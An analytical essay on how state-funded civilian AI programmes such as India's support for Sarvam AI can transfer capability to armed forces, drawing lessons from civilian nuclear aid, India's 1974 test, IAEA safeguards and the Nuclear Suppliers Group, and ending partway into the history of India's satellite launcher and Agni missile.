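# How civilian AI programmes feed military capabilities, and which safeguards have limited it

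## How a civilian programme can add to military power

Sarvam AI, an Indian company, receives government money and computing power worth ₹246.72 crore (about 2.5 billion rupees) to build language and speech models for Indian languages and public services, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). In October 2026 the company agreed to design and deploy AI for India's army, navy and air force, and IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists the model Sarvam 105B among the tools for the work. Sarvam trained that model on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*.

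Technologies moved between civilian and military use long before AI. Reactors, rockets, satellites and computers have all done so, sometimes because a government planned it and sometimes despite a promise that it would not happen.

An AI adoption programme, such as the IndiaAI Mission, is a state programme that spreads the use of AI by paying for models, computing power, training or procurement. Transfer means the movement of equipment, knowledge, software, money or people from a civilian programme to military use. It is narrower than the general benefit an army gets from a rich economy with many skilled people, which some writers think matters more. When armed forces adopt technology first developed for civilians, as in Sarvam's agreement, it is usually called spin-on. Spin-off is the reverse, when civilians adopt technology first developed for the military, and the standard example is the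 internet, which grew out of an American military network.

A technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes. According to the Potomac Institute, an American research organisation, the US Congress once wrote a very similar definition into law and applied it to services, standards and even purchasing methods. The term fits almost everything, including boots and lorries. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, written for start-up founders, says the term has no clear and useful definition, and treats dual use as a strategy that a company chooses. Calling AI dual-use therefore tells us little. It is more useful to know how a civilian technology reaches an army, how much the conversion costs, and whether anyone can see it happening.

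### Five channels

Transfer can run through any of five channels:

- People: an engineer learns to train models on a public grant, then takes a job with a missile maker.
- Knowledge: a university publishes a way to spot diseased crops in satellite pictures, and an air force analyst uses it to spot vehicles.
- Equipment and computing power: a public data centre that runs climate models rents its idle hours to a navy.
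- Software and models: an army downloads a free translation model and points it at intercepted messages.
- Institutions and money: a civilian innovation grant keeps a small company alive until the defence ministry becomes its main customer.

Real cases combine these routes. The IndiaAI Mission supplied computing power, Sarvam used it to build a model, and the armed forces will get the model along with the people who know how to adapt it.

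In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI calls the expense of adapting civilian technology for military use "convertibility costs". These include extra research, fitting the technology to military hardware, testing it, and making it work alongside existing defence systems. Foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, lower these costs because a single model already has some ability at many tasks. For example, a model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports. But some costs remain, and Sarvam's agreement largely lists work that incurs them, namely design, development, deployment and later technical support.

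### Unwanted by whom?

Transfer is unwanted when it breaks a promise or a rule, or when it helps a military that the funder or supplier did not mean to help. A foreign military may gain, as when a government pays for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and a rival's army downloads it. A country's own military may also gain from something that someone promised or funded as civilian. India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From Canada's point of view, this helped a foreign military, so whether a transfer is unwanted, and in which way, depends on whose wishes we consider.

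Many governments want their armed forces to gain from civilian programmes, and they count it as a success. *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), from the UK Cabinet Office, announces the first winners of a scheme that backs British AI companies. Its title openly states the military benefit and puts it first.

Armed forces have respectable reasons to draw on domestic civilian AI. One that depends on a foreign supplier is subject to that supplier's terms and to the politics of the supplier's government. India's military headquarters said it wanted "secure, sovereign and scalable" AI (Hindustan Times, *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities*, 2026). The government may go further and ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid advanced foreign ones (Business Standard, *Govt likely to push for use of domestic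 AI models in critical sectors*, 2026). Another reason is money. The Potomac Institute describes the purpose of dual use as cheaper, better and more readily available military systems, which an army gets by using commercial research and economies of scale. A government would also find it hard to defend to taxpayers paying for the same language model twice, once for clinics and once for the army.

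Military demands can also set back a programme's civilian work. In the 1990s the Clinton administration set up the Technology Reinvestment Project to advance commercial technologies that the military needed, and its supporters hoped it would also give American firms an edge in world markets. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes from the project that political pressure makes it hard to keep defence requirements from displacing commercial ones. The same could happen in an AI programme if its best engineers end up on defence projects and its work for clinics is delayed.

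A government that announces at the outset that it will share the results with its armed forces at least does not deceive anyone. Sarvam's case looks closer to this than to a broken promise. The Press Information Bureau's description is almost entirely about public services, but it also gives "strategic autonomy" as a reason for building models at home, and it does not limit the support to civilian uses.

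### Telling military use from civilian use

The nature of a technology limits what anyone can do to prevent its transfer from civilian to military use. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, makes this argument about arms-control treaties, judging a technology by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on the technology's size and appearance, whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, where and how their owners deploy them, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more to verify compliance when distinguishability is low, and they learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration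 is high. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI and describes an ideal inspection as one that would reveal only whether a state was complying.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted twenty-four weapons technologies by these properties and looked at what became of attempts to limit them. Some of their results:

| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets after about 1970: treaties, with few difficulties over dual use | Warships: treaties, with states relying on their own intelligence |
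| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties, with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after about 1970: no new limits |

A technology can move from one category to another, for example when its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles, and talks on a missile freeze failed when it refused the inspections that the United States thought necessary. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and looked quite different from space launchers. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed agreements limiting missiles.

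A nuclear reactor's spent fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. An outside observer can't tell which use the owner intends, so inspectors have to go inside. States have accepted this because nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and most of the army, so an inspector who counts fuel rods learns little about either. West German officials did worry in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but the secrets they wanted to protect were nuclear ones. Inspectors can also take physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that arms-control verification rests on such measurements, which trained experts can check independently against objective standards.

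A language model does badly on both properties. Hickey rates how clearly each ingredient and later stage in making one reveals a military purpose. Algorithms get "very low", data "low", and computing power low to medium. Only military hardware, at the end of the process, gets "high". A finished model is also easy to adapt to a particular task, because fine-tuning (the further training this requires) takes far less data than the original training did. The model can also fit on a portable drive, since 105 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 210 gigabytes.

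Military use of AI is harder to rule out when the technology is integrated into civilian products and government services. Sarvam 105B runs the company's general assistant, Indus, and the company also builds AI for the agency behind India's national identity system. An inspector who wanted to rule out military use of Sarvam's models would have to examine what its customers do with them, and those customers have their own secrets. Inspecting the model itself would not help much. Research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that AI experts at large would accept as conclusive, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control*. Even a perfect reading of the parameters would show what the model can do, but not who is using it or for what.

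AI chips are the closest counterpart to uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that verified accounts of specialised AI chips could help in checking compliance with AI treaties, as verified accounts of uranium do for nuclear treaties. Hickey also thinks computing power is the most promising place to look, partly because a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But counting chips does not show what they computed. AI inspectors might have to detect violations from a limited view of source code and models, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. Hickey calls control of computing power "a coarse tool" because it tends to cut civilian and military capacity alike.

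Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the bottom right-hand box of the table, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. That seems right for treaties, but it extrapolates from twenty-four technologies that are all weapons or weapon platforms. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out enabling technologies such as electricity, and AI is more like electricity than like a battleship. They also write about rival states. A research council monitoring its own grant-holders has just as much trouble telling a civilian model from a military one, but it doesn't risk revealing secrets to an enemy. A domestic funding rule might therefore work even if a treaty would not.

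### What would count as evidence

To show that a civilian programme strengthened an army, one would have to establish that the thing in question came from the programme, that the armed forces obtained it, that they used it, and that they could not have got something as good elsewhere for similar money. People who write about transfer often establish only the first two.

The evidence for the origin of Sarvam's model is strong, because the company itself names the source of its computing power. The October agreement is good evidence that the armed forces will obtain the model, but they have yet to use it. Sarvam's own comparisons suggest that they could have downloaded a model of similar general ability for free. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Sarvam 105B scored 78.7 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.1. On a test of repairing real software, Sarvam's model scored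 45.0 and the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.6. Sarvam's model was well ahead in Indian languages, where it won about 90% of comparisons. So the military probably gains little general capability from the civilian programme, and benefits mainly from the model's ability in Indian languages and from having a domestic supplier that will adapt and maintain the system.

Researchers mostly have to rely on rough evidence that a civilian programme is adding to military power, most obviously contracts. A contract records the money committed and its intended use, but the work may produce nothing useful. Contracts may also be secret, and an army can download an open-weight model without one.

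Job moves show some of the transfers of AI skill that contracts miss, because much of that skill lies with individual people. But a count of engineers who left public laboratories for defence firms includes those whose new jobs have no direct link to military technology, such as maintaining the payroll system. It also omits engineers who stay with an employer that moves into military work. For example, Sarvam will do its military work through a division called Chanakya, and an engineer who transferred there from the public-service side would not be counted because they would still have the same employer.

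Published papers, especially those with civilian and military co-authors, are good evidence that people shared knowledge but poor evidence that anyone fielded the result. Hickey points out that developers often test civilian applications in the open while militaries typically test theirs covertly, so the most useful transfers may be the least documented in published work. All of these measures also make a country that publishes its contracts and lets its officers write papers look as though it transfers more than a country that does neither, so low counts from a secretive state are very weak evidence that it transfers little.

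### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any rule, inspection, contract term or institutional separation meant to limit transfer. In an inspection, outsiders check what a facility is doing, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material. A peaceful-use pledge is a recipient's promise to use what it receives only for civilian purposes. A civil clause limits a research fund or a university to civilian work. A usage policy lists what a supplier's customers may and may not do with its model or service, and the supplier threatens to cut off those who break it. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers, and states often screen foreign researchers as well. Institutional separation keeps civilian and defence work in different organisations, or at least in different teams and on different computers.

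Each of these safeguards covers some channels and misses others. An export rule can stop chips at the border but does not affect an engineer who changes jobs at home. Separating civilian and military work can keep staff and data apart while both sides still use the same software. Sarvam is also an example of this. IANS describes Chanakya as a "firewalled" division, but Chanakya uses the same Sarvam 105B model that anyone can download.

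## Civilian nuclear aid, India's 1974 test and the wider record

Governments have tried almost all of these safeguards on nuclear energy over seventy years, leaving a fuller record than exists for any other dual-use technology. Several of today's controls date back to one failure, when India used its Canadian-supplied reactor for its nuclear test beneath the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974.

### The reactor at Trombay

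In December 1953 US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, an offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that would use it peacefully. India had already negotiated an agreement on reactor technology with France in 1951. According to Jayita Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, this was the first such agreement between any two countries. India and France both disliked American censorship of nuclear information.

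Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the two governments signed the formal agreement in April 1956. The reactor was part of Canada's contribution to the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for developing countries in Asia. Under the terms summarised in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation, while India provided the site, facilities, and local labour and materials. Canada also promised training, and technical experts for construction and initial operation.

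The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs to run, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. This contribution gave the reactor its name, CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor, U.S." Over the next two decades the United States also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers. CIRUS started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai, and ran until 2010.

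In return, India pledged in the 1956 agreement to use the reactor for "peaceful purposes only", and the American contract for the heavy water contained a similar condition, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Neither document defined "peaceful" or gave inspectors a way to check compliance.

The agreement lacked safeguards partly because of when it was negotiated. The IAEA did not open until 1957, so there was no international inspectorate in 1956. In a declassified American memorandum of a telephone call, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, a Canadian official says his government negotiated the agreement "before any stress was being put on safeguards". He says Canada could not then add them to a supplementary agreement because the original had none. He was ringing back because the American he was speaking to had harshly criticised the omission.

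Canada secured stronger safeguards on its next project, a power station in Rajasthan that it helped India build under a 1963 agreement. The two governments again promised to use the plutonium and other fissionable material only for peaceful purposes. This time they also brought in inspectors through a three-way safeguards agreement with the IAEA, though it did not cover CIRUS.

The plutonium in a reactor's spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until a reprocessing plant separates it. India opened such a plant at Trombay in the mid-1960s. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), one of the main studies of this subject, the political scientist Nicholas Miller writes that India used its energy programme to justify such plants. The justification had some basis, because India has little uranium of its own and its planners hoped to run a later generation of power stations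 on plutonium. But India had enough uranium to fuel CIRUS, so by the middle of the decade it could produce separated plutonium without further help from foreign governments, and it had not yet broken any promises.

### Was the explosion peaceful?

By the late 1960s the suppliers knew that India defined "peaceful" more broadly than they did. According to the National Security Archive, signs that India might be developing a nuclear device unsettled Canada in 1968, and India insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", including explosions. American officials considered India's plans for peaceful explosions "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability. In 1970 the United States told India that it would treat an explosion using plutonium from CIRUS as a breach of the heavy-water contract. The next year Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira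 Gandhi that an explosion would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation, but she did not accept Canada's interpretation.

After the test, India called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promises. This defence was better than it now sounds. The American government had studied for years whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred explosions for similar purposes. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, has an article promising its members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. India had refused to join the treaty. Its promises covered only particular supplies, and their text did not mention explosions.

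But the same treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to build nuclear explosives for any purpose, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. India also knew how its supplier understood the promise and had received two formal warnings, which weakens its appeal to the wording. An opinion piece from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) says that India "cheated on its agreements". In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work on the device, said publicly that it had been a bomb. The suppliers seem to have the stronger case on what everyone understood by 1971, and India on what the parties had written down in 1956.

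Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not take back the reactor, the heavy water or the training. The reactor, CIRUS, later made much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile, according to Dawn. The American government was slow to admit that its heavy water had been in the reactor, and congressional staff needed about two years to find out. If a supplier can be vague about its part in a case this famous, the origins of less visible transfers must often go unrecorded.

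India would probably have obtained plutonium eventually without Canada. France was a possible supplier, and in 1985 India started up a larger research reactor of its own design. But that was eleven years after the test, and the reactor's builders had gained much of their expertise on CIRUS. The aid probably brought an Indian bomb forward by some years, but it is much harder to argue that India would never have had one without it.

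### Two thousand agreements

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined whether India was typical. He assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state undertook to help another with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received aid were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Case studies of India and Pakistan supported the statistical findings.

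Fuhrmann also found that the type of aid hardly matters, which is awkward for suppliers. Aid that seems safer than equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors, still raised the likelihood that a country would seek a bomb and eventually get one. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

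Several later cases fit this pattern. Fuhrmann recalls in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States gave Iran a research reactor, its fuel, and shielded "hot cells" for handling radioactive material, all for civilian use, while the two countries were allies. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran used fuel pellets irradiated in that reactor for secret experiments in separating plutonium. North Korean scientists had trained in the Soviet Union, and South African scientists in the United States, under civilian cooperation agreements. Neither supplier could do much about how the trainees used their skills after they went home.

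Fuhrmann writes that states become "much more likely" to want and build nuclear weapons as they accumulate aid, particularly if an international crisis follows. This is a relative increase, and the baseline risk is very small. In Miller's data, a country without a working power reactor had about a 0.25% chance of starting a weapons programme in any one year. If aid multiplied that risk by five, it would still be little more than 1% a year. Over thirty years and several dozen recipients, however, that difference would add up to several extra weapons programmes.

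*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) examined help from a different source, the IAEA. The agency inspects nuclear plants, but it also promotes nuclear technology and runs a technical cooperation programme that gives poorer members equipment, advice and training. According to Miller's summary, Brown and Kaplow found that states were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons if they had received this help with the fuel cycle. The fuel cycle is the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel, including the steps that matter most for a bomb. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme may therefore have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons, which the agency exists partly to stop.

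### Miller's comparison

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Writers on the subject had usually assumed that they are, for three reasons. A power programme gives a country skills and material it could use to build weapons. It creates a nuclear bureaucracy that may want a weapons programme to increase its own budget and prestige. It also provides political cover, because the country can say its enrichment plant is for making reactor fuel.

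He lists twenty-eight countries that had power reactors, or had begun to build them, and never pursued a weapon. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, all of which were in tense regions. Seventeen countries pursued weapons between 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to an electricity grid, and 2009. Ten of them had a power programme at some point during the effort, but only five started the power programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

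His main comparisons come out as follows.

| | No power reactor | Power reactor running or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that ended with a weapon | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated the programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 15.2% | 48.1% |
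| Years of weapons pursuit in which the United States imposed sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

Miller gives reasons to doubt that the top row, with its risk two and a half times as high, supports the pessimists. Countries that build power stations are richer and more industrial than those that don't, so they are more capable of building bombs anyway. When he allowed for industrial capacity and income, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high with a power programme as without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He ran nine versions of the analysis, with different definitions of a power programme and different controls. The estimated effect of a power programme was slightly negative in seven of them and statistically indistinguishable from zero in all nine.

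These results rest on very few events. The percentages in the top row represent about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years with a power reactor, and eleven in 5,418 without. If Iran is excluded, because its half-built power station stood idle when its weapons programme began, the raw association weakens a good deal. Miller's study is good evidence against a large effect of power stations, but a moderate increase in risk could easily go undetected, and he says himself that the statistical power is limited.

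The row on successful programmes is fragile too, because it depends on how North Korea is classified. Miller counts it as having no power programme, since it hid its reactors for years and satellite pictures showed no power lines leading from them. If North Korea is counted as having one, countries with power programmes succeeded half the time and the others 28.5% of the time.

### Why a power station can get in the way

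Miller's explanation, in the lower half of the table, is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. A country building power stations buys from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies many chances to watch and infiltrate. Its reactors and research centres are visible, and inspectors usually visit them. The agencies therefore rarely miss a weapons programme in such a country. Judging by the figures, they are not much more accurate overall, with 37% of assessments correct where there is a power programme and 33% where there is none. But their errors are more often overestimates, and an alarmed government is more likely to act. Miller's sixty assessments are only those that the American government has chosen to declassify, and it may be slow to release its worst misses.

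A country that relies on nuclear power is also vulnerable to threats to cut off its fuel. Miller counted thirty-one countries with working nuclear power and only twelve that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The rest have to import them, and a cut-off would eventually stop their power stations. When Taiwanese officials discussed American demands about their nuclear programme in 1977, most said Taiwan had to accept, because it would soon get half its electricity from nuclear power and the Americans controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, though fear of losing American military protection mattered at least as much as the threats to their fuel supply.

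Sweden's government set up a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, explicitly intending it to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By 1963 officials had worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium from the United States would be cheaper than the Swedish design. The United States had kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice, and required inspections as a condition of supply. Sweden went on to build nuclear power stations but no nuclear weapons.

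All these countries were friends of the United States, and Miller admits that they are easy cases for his theory. Four countries acquired weapons despite having power programmes, but each faced little or no threat of sanctions. France built its bomb before the United States took much interest in preventing proliferation. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue whether or not they built the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it wanted the two governments' cooperation on other matters.

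### Whether the two studies conflict

Fuhrmann and Miller mostly measured different things, though their results look contradictory and people cite them against each other. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for training courses, research reactors and small transfers of know-how. Miller counted power reactors and deliberately left out research reactors. India appears in Miller's data as a country with a power programme, but the plutonium for its 1974 test came from CIRUS, a research reactor that his definition excludes. His definition also excludes the Iranian reactor in Fuhrmann's account and the reactor that France sold to Iraq and Israel bombed in 1981.

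Miller lists twenty-four countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power station. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven countries that Miller classes as having pursued weapons with no power programme. These five can therefore count, without contradiction, as aid recipients that went on to seek a bomb in Fuhrmann's analysis, provided the aid came first, and as evidence that countries seek bombs without power stations in Miller's.

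If both findings hold, the riskiest aid may be small-scale aid, such as research reactors and training programmes. These pass on skills and sometimes material, but they attract less attention than power stations, and losing them would not disrupt the recipient's electricity supply. Miller suggests something similar, noting that ending a cooperation agreement does the recipient little harm, while crippling its power industry does a great deal.

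It is harder to tell whether the aid or the wish for a bomb came first. A government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor, and aid will then appear in the statistics to lead to weapons. There is plenty of evidence that this happens, and Sweden planned it that way. In five of Miller's cases (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), the country began building power reactors after it had started its weapons programme. Miller tries to deal with this by testing whether reactors in one year predict a new weapons programme in the next, but a government may have privately wanted a bomb long before any decision a researcher can date.

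Suppliers' choice of recipients further complicates the evidence. In a companion study of why states give nuclear aid, Fuhrmann found that they give it to strengthen allies, to draw closer to their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. Because an enemy's enemy already has a rival, it might want nuclear weapons with or without a training programme. Statistical controls for rivalries and past disputes can remove some of this bias, but researchers cannot assign reactors at random to test their effect.

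So some of the association Fuhrmann found probably reflects states that wanted a bomb and sought help, but it would be surprising if that explained all of it. Even a determined government needs people who know how to do the work, and in India aid made a difference even though the government had not yet committed itself to a bomb when the aid arrived.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree more sharply about policy. Fuhrmann wants suppliers to make customers promise not to build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Miller thinks the United States should sell more reactors, because customers who depend on American supplies will listen to American objections. He thinks it should not insist on such promises, since customers can turn to Russia. When he wrote, American companies had won export sales for only four of the sixty reactors under construction worldwide. Which of them is right depends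 on whether the customer still needs the supplier. Taiwan still needed its supplier, but India could use its own uranium in a reactor it already had.

### IAEA inspection

The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. This closed the gap that CIRUS had exposed, at least for these members, because inspection of a reactor no longer depends on the date or wording of its sales contract.

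The method is similar to a bank audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps a running account of what enters and leaves each plant. Inspectors check these records, count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, seal containers and install cameras. From time to time the operator stops and measures everything in the plant, and the inspectors compare the result with the records. They then have to explain any shortfall.

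A plant's records of nuclear material never balance perfectly, so inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much soon enough for other governments to react.

This is manageable for a research reactor but much harder at a big reprocessing plant. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, and inspectors could not detect the loss of one from the books alone. They make up for this with cameras, seals and more frequent checks, but the accounting that makes nuclear inspection attractive as a model has limits even for plutonium.

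India offers some of the best evidence that inspection affects behaviour. By 1974 it had power stations at Tarapur, supplied by the United States, and in Rajasthan, supplied by Canada, and both were open to inspectors. It took the plutonium for its test from the CIRUS reactor, which inspectors could not visit. We can't be sure that inspections at all three would have stopped the test, because India never faced that choice.

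North Korea did have to face IAEA inspection, with mixed results. It joined the NPT in 1985 but told the agency about its reactors only in 1992. Once inspectors had access, the agency's analysis indicated that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspections found evidence of the plutonium production, though late, but did not stop North Korea from testing a weapon in 2006.

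Fuhrmann writes that motivated states can get round the rules "with relative ease", naming Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Korea. All four did evade them, but Miller lists all four among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons and did not acquire them. Inspections don't explain all of these outcomes, since a war stopped Iraq and American pressure did much to stop South Korea. Still, it is easier for a state to evade safeguards for a while than for as long as it needs to build a bomb.

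### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After the Indian test, the main exporting countries began meeting to agree on common terms of sale, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Until then, a buyer who disliked one supplier's conditions could try another. The group's guidelines call for IAEA safeguards on exports and a promise of peaceful use. That promise must now expressly exclude any nuclear explosive, a condition that would have prevented the argument over CIRUS.

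The group's first guidelines still allowed a country to have some plants under inspection and others not, as India did. In 1978 the United States refused nuclear exports to any non-nuclear state that did not accept safeguards on everything, including plants it had built for itself. The group adopted the same rule in 1992, according to Miller. Canada's terms also became much stricter than they had been in 1956. When it resumed nuclear trade with India, its regulator agreed to arrangements that allow Canadian exports only to Indian facilities that comply with IAEA safeguards, Canadian Manufacturing reported.

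The clearest successes of supplier pressure came in the 1970s, when Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, each saying it was for nuclear energy. Miller finds that the United States wholly or partly succeeded each time, by stopping the sale or adding safeguards. These successes came more from American diplomacy than from the work of a committee, though common rules must have made it easier to assure allied suppliers that competitors would not take the orders they refused.

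The group achieved less against India itself. Its 1992 rule barred members from selling India civilian nuclear technology. Edward Levine's *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide* (2015) explains that the bar applied because India refused to join the NPT. India built more weapons anyway and tested again in 1998. But the embargo hurt its power programme, which is partly why India wanted the nuclear agreement it announced with the United States in July 2005. In 2008 the suppliers made an exception for India, which opened its civilian plants to inspectors and kept its military ones closed. Critics saw this as a reward for breaking the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's commentator wrote that President Bush had "unilaterally shattered" the guidelines that India's own test had brought about. Supporters could answer that inspectors would gain access to reactors they had never seen.

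The group also depends on its members' willingness to enforce its terms. China joined in 2004 but, Miller notes, still traded nuclear goods with Pakistan. It had become more cautious about nuclear exports than in the early 1980s, when it gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors who check only a state's declared material will miss whatever it doesn't declare. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors. After Israel bombed its French-supplied reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. American intelligence did no better than the IAEA. A 1983 CIA report found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and assumed that the country would first need to import a large reactor, as India had.

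In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can sign to supplement their ordinary safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors may visit more places at short notice. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, which may contain traces of enriched uranium or plutonium long after the material has gone.

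South Korea gave an early sign that this worked. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, it admitted that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium without telling the IAEA. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but the older system had missed it. However, the protocol is voluntary, and a state with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. It is also least effective against the route to a bomb that is hardest to detect. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that most countries that independently developed gas centrifuges to enrich uranium did so undetected.

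These controls do little about the trained scientists Fuhrmann describes. The protocol requires states to report some of their research, but inspectors do not track what people know.

### What depends on counting

IAEA accounting works because plutonium is a physical substance, so removing 8 kilograms from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short. Copying a language model leaves the original in place, and an inventory shows no shortfall however many copies exist. Software also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", since a single copy is enough to supply an entire army. The Additional Protocol relies on physical traces, such as uranium dust that a swab can pick up from an empty room. A computer that once ran a military version of a model carries no comparable residue after its owner has wiped the disks.

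Suppliers also had leverage over Taiwan and South Korea because reactors need a continuing supply of fuel. An army that has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, which leaves the developer in Canada's position after 1974. A customer who uses a model through the supplier's servers is more like Taiwan, because the supplier can cut off access. Advanced chips fall in between. Inspectors can count them, and they wear out and become outdated, but they keep working for years after the seller stops supplying them.

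Other nuclear safeguards do not depend on counting material. A funder can specify forbidden uses before it hands over the money, as suppliers eventually did with explosives, and can make future help depend on past conduct. Intelligence agencies found many weapons programmes by tracking purchases and people, which could also be done for AI. But a state that breaks its promise about nuclear material risks inspectors discovering that some is missing, and there is no comparable measurement for checking a promise about software.

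## India's satellite launcher and the Agni missile

Much of what India got from its first foreign partners in space was training and published reports, which are harder to count than rocket motors or fuel rods. On 18 July 1980, India put a 35-kilogram satellite into orbit with its own launcher, the SLV-3. On 22 May 1989, it tested the Agni, a missile that used the SLV-3's first stage. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the engineer who had managed the launcher project, designed the missile.

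### Asking for the Scout

Indian rocketry began in November 1963 with the launch of an American sounding rocket (a small rocket that carries instruments into the upper atmosphere and falls back) from Thumba, a fishing town in Kerala. NASA had trained the first Indian launch crews, including Kalam, who spent about four months at its centres. He trained partly at Wallops Island in Virginia, where NASA was flying the Scout, a four-stage solid-fuel rocket for small satellites.

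China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. Soon afterwards Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and Vikram Sarabhai, who led the space programme, asked the United States about building a launcher like its Scout rocket. *Space for Development* (Maharaj, 2011) reconstructs the American response from declassified files. Arnold Frutkin of NASA told Bhabha in March 1965 that other countries could in principle buy Scouts for scientific research, but that the State Department would have to decide on any transfer of the technology. Frutkin had privately estimated that a launcher and its launch site would cost India $55–65 million and take seven to ten years, but the work took fifteen.

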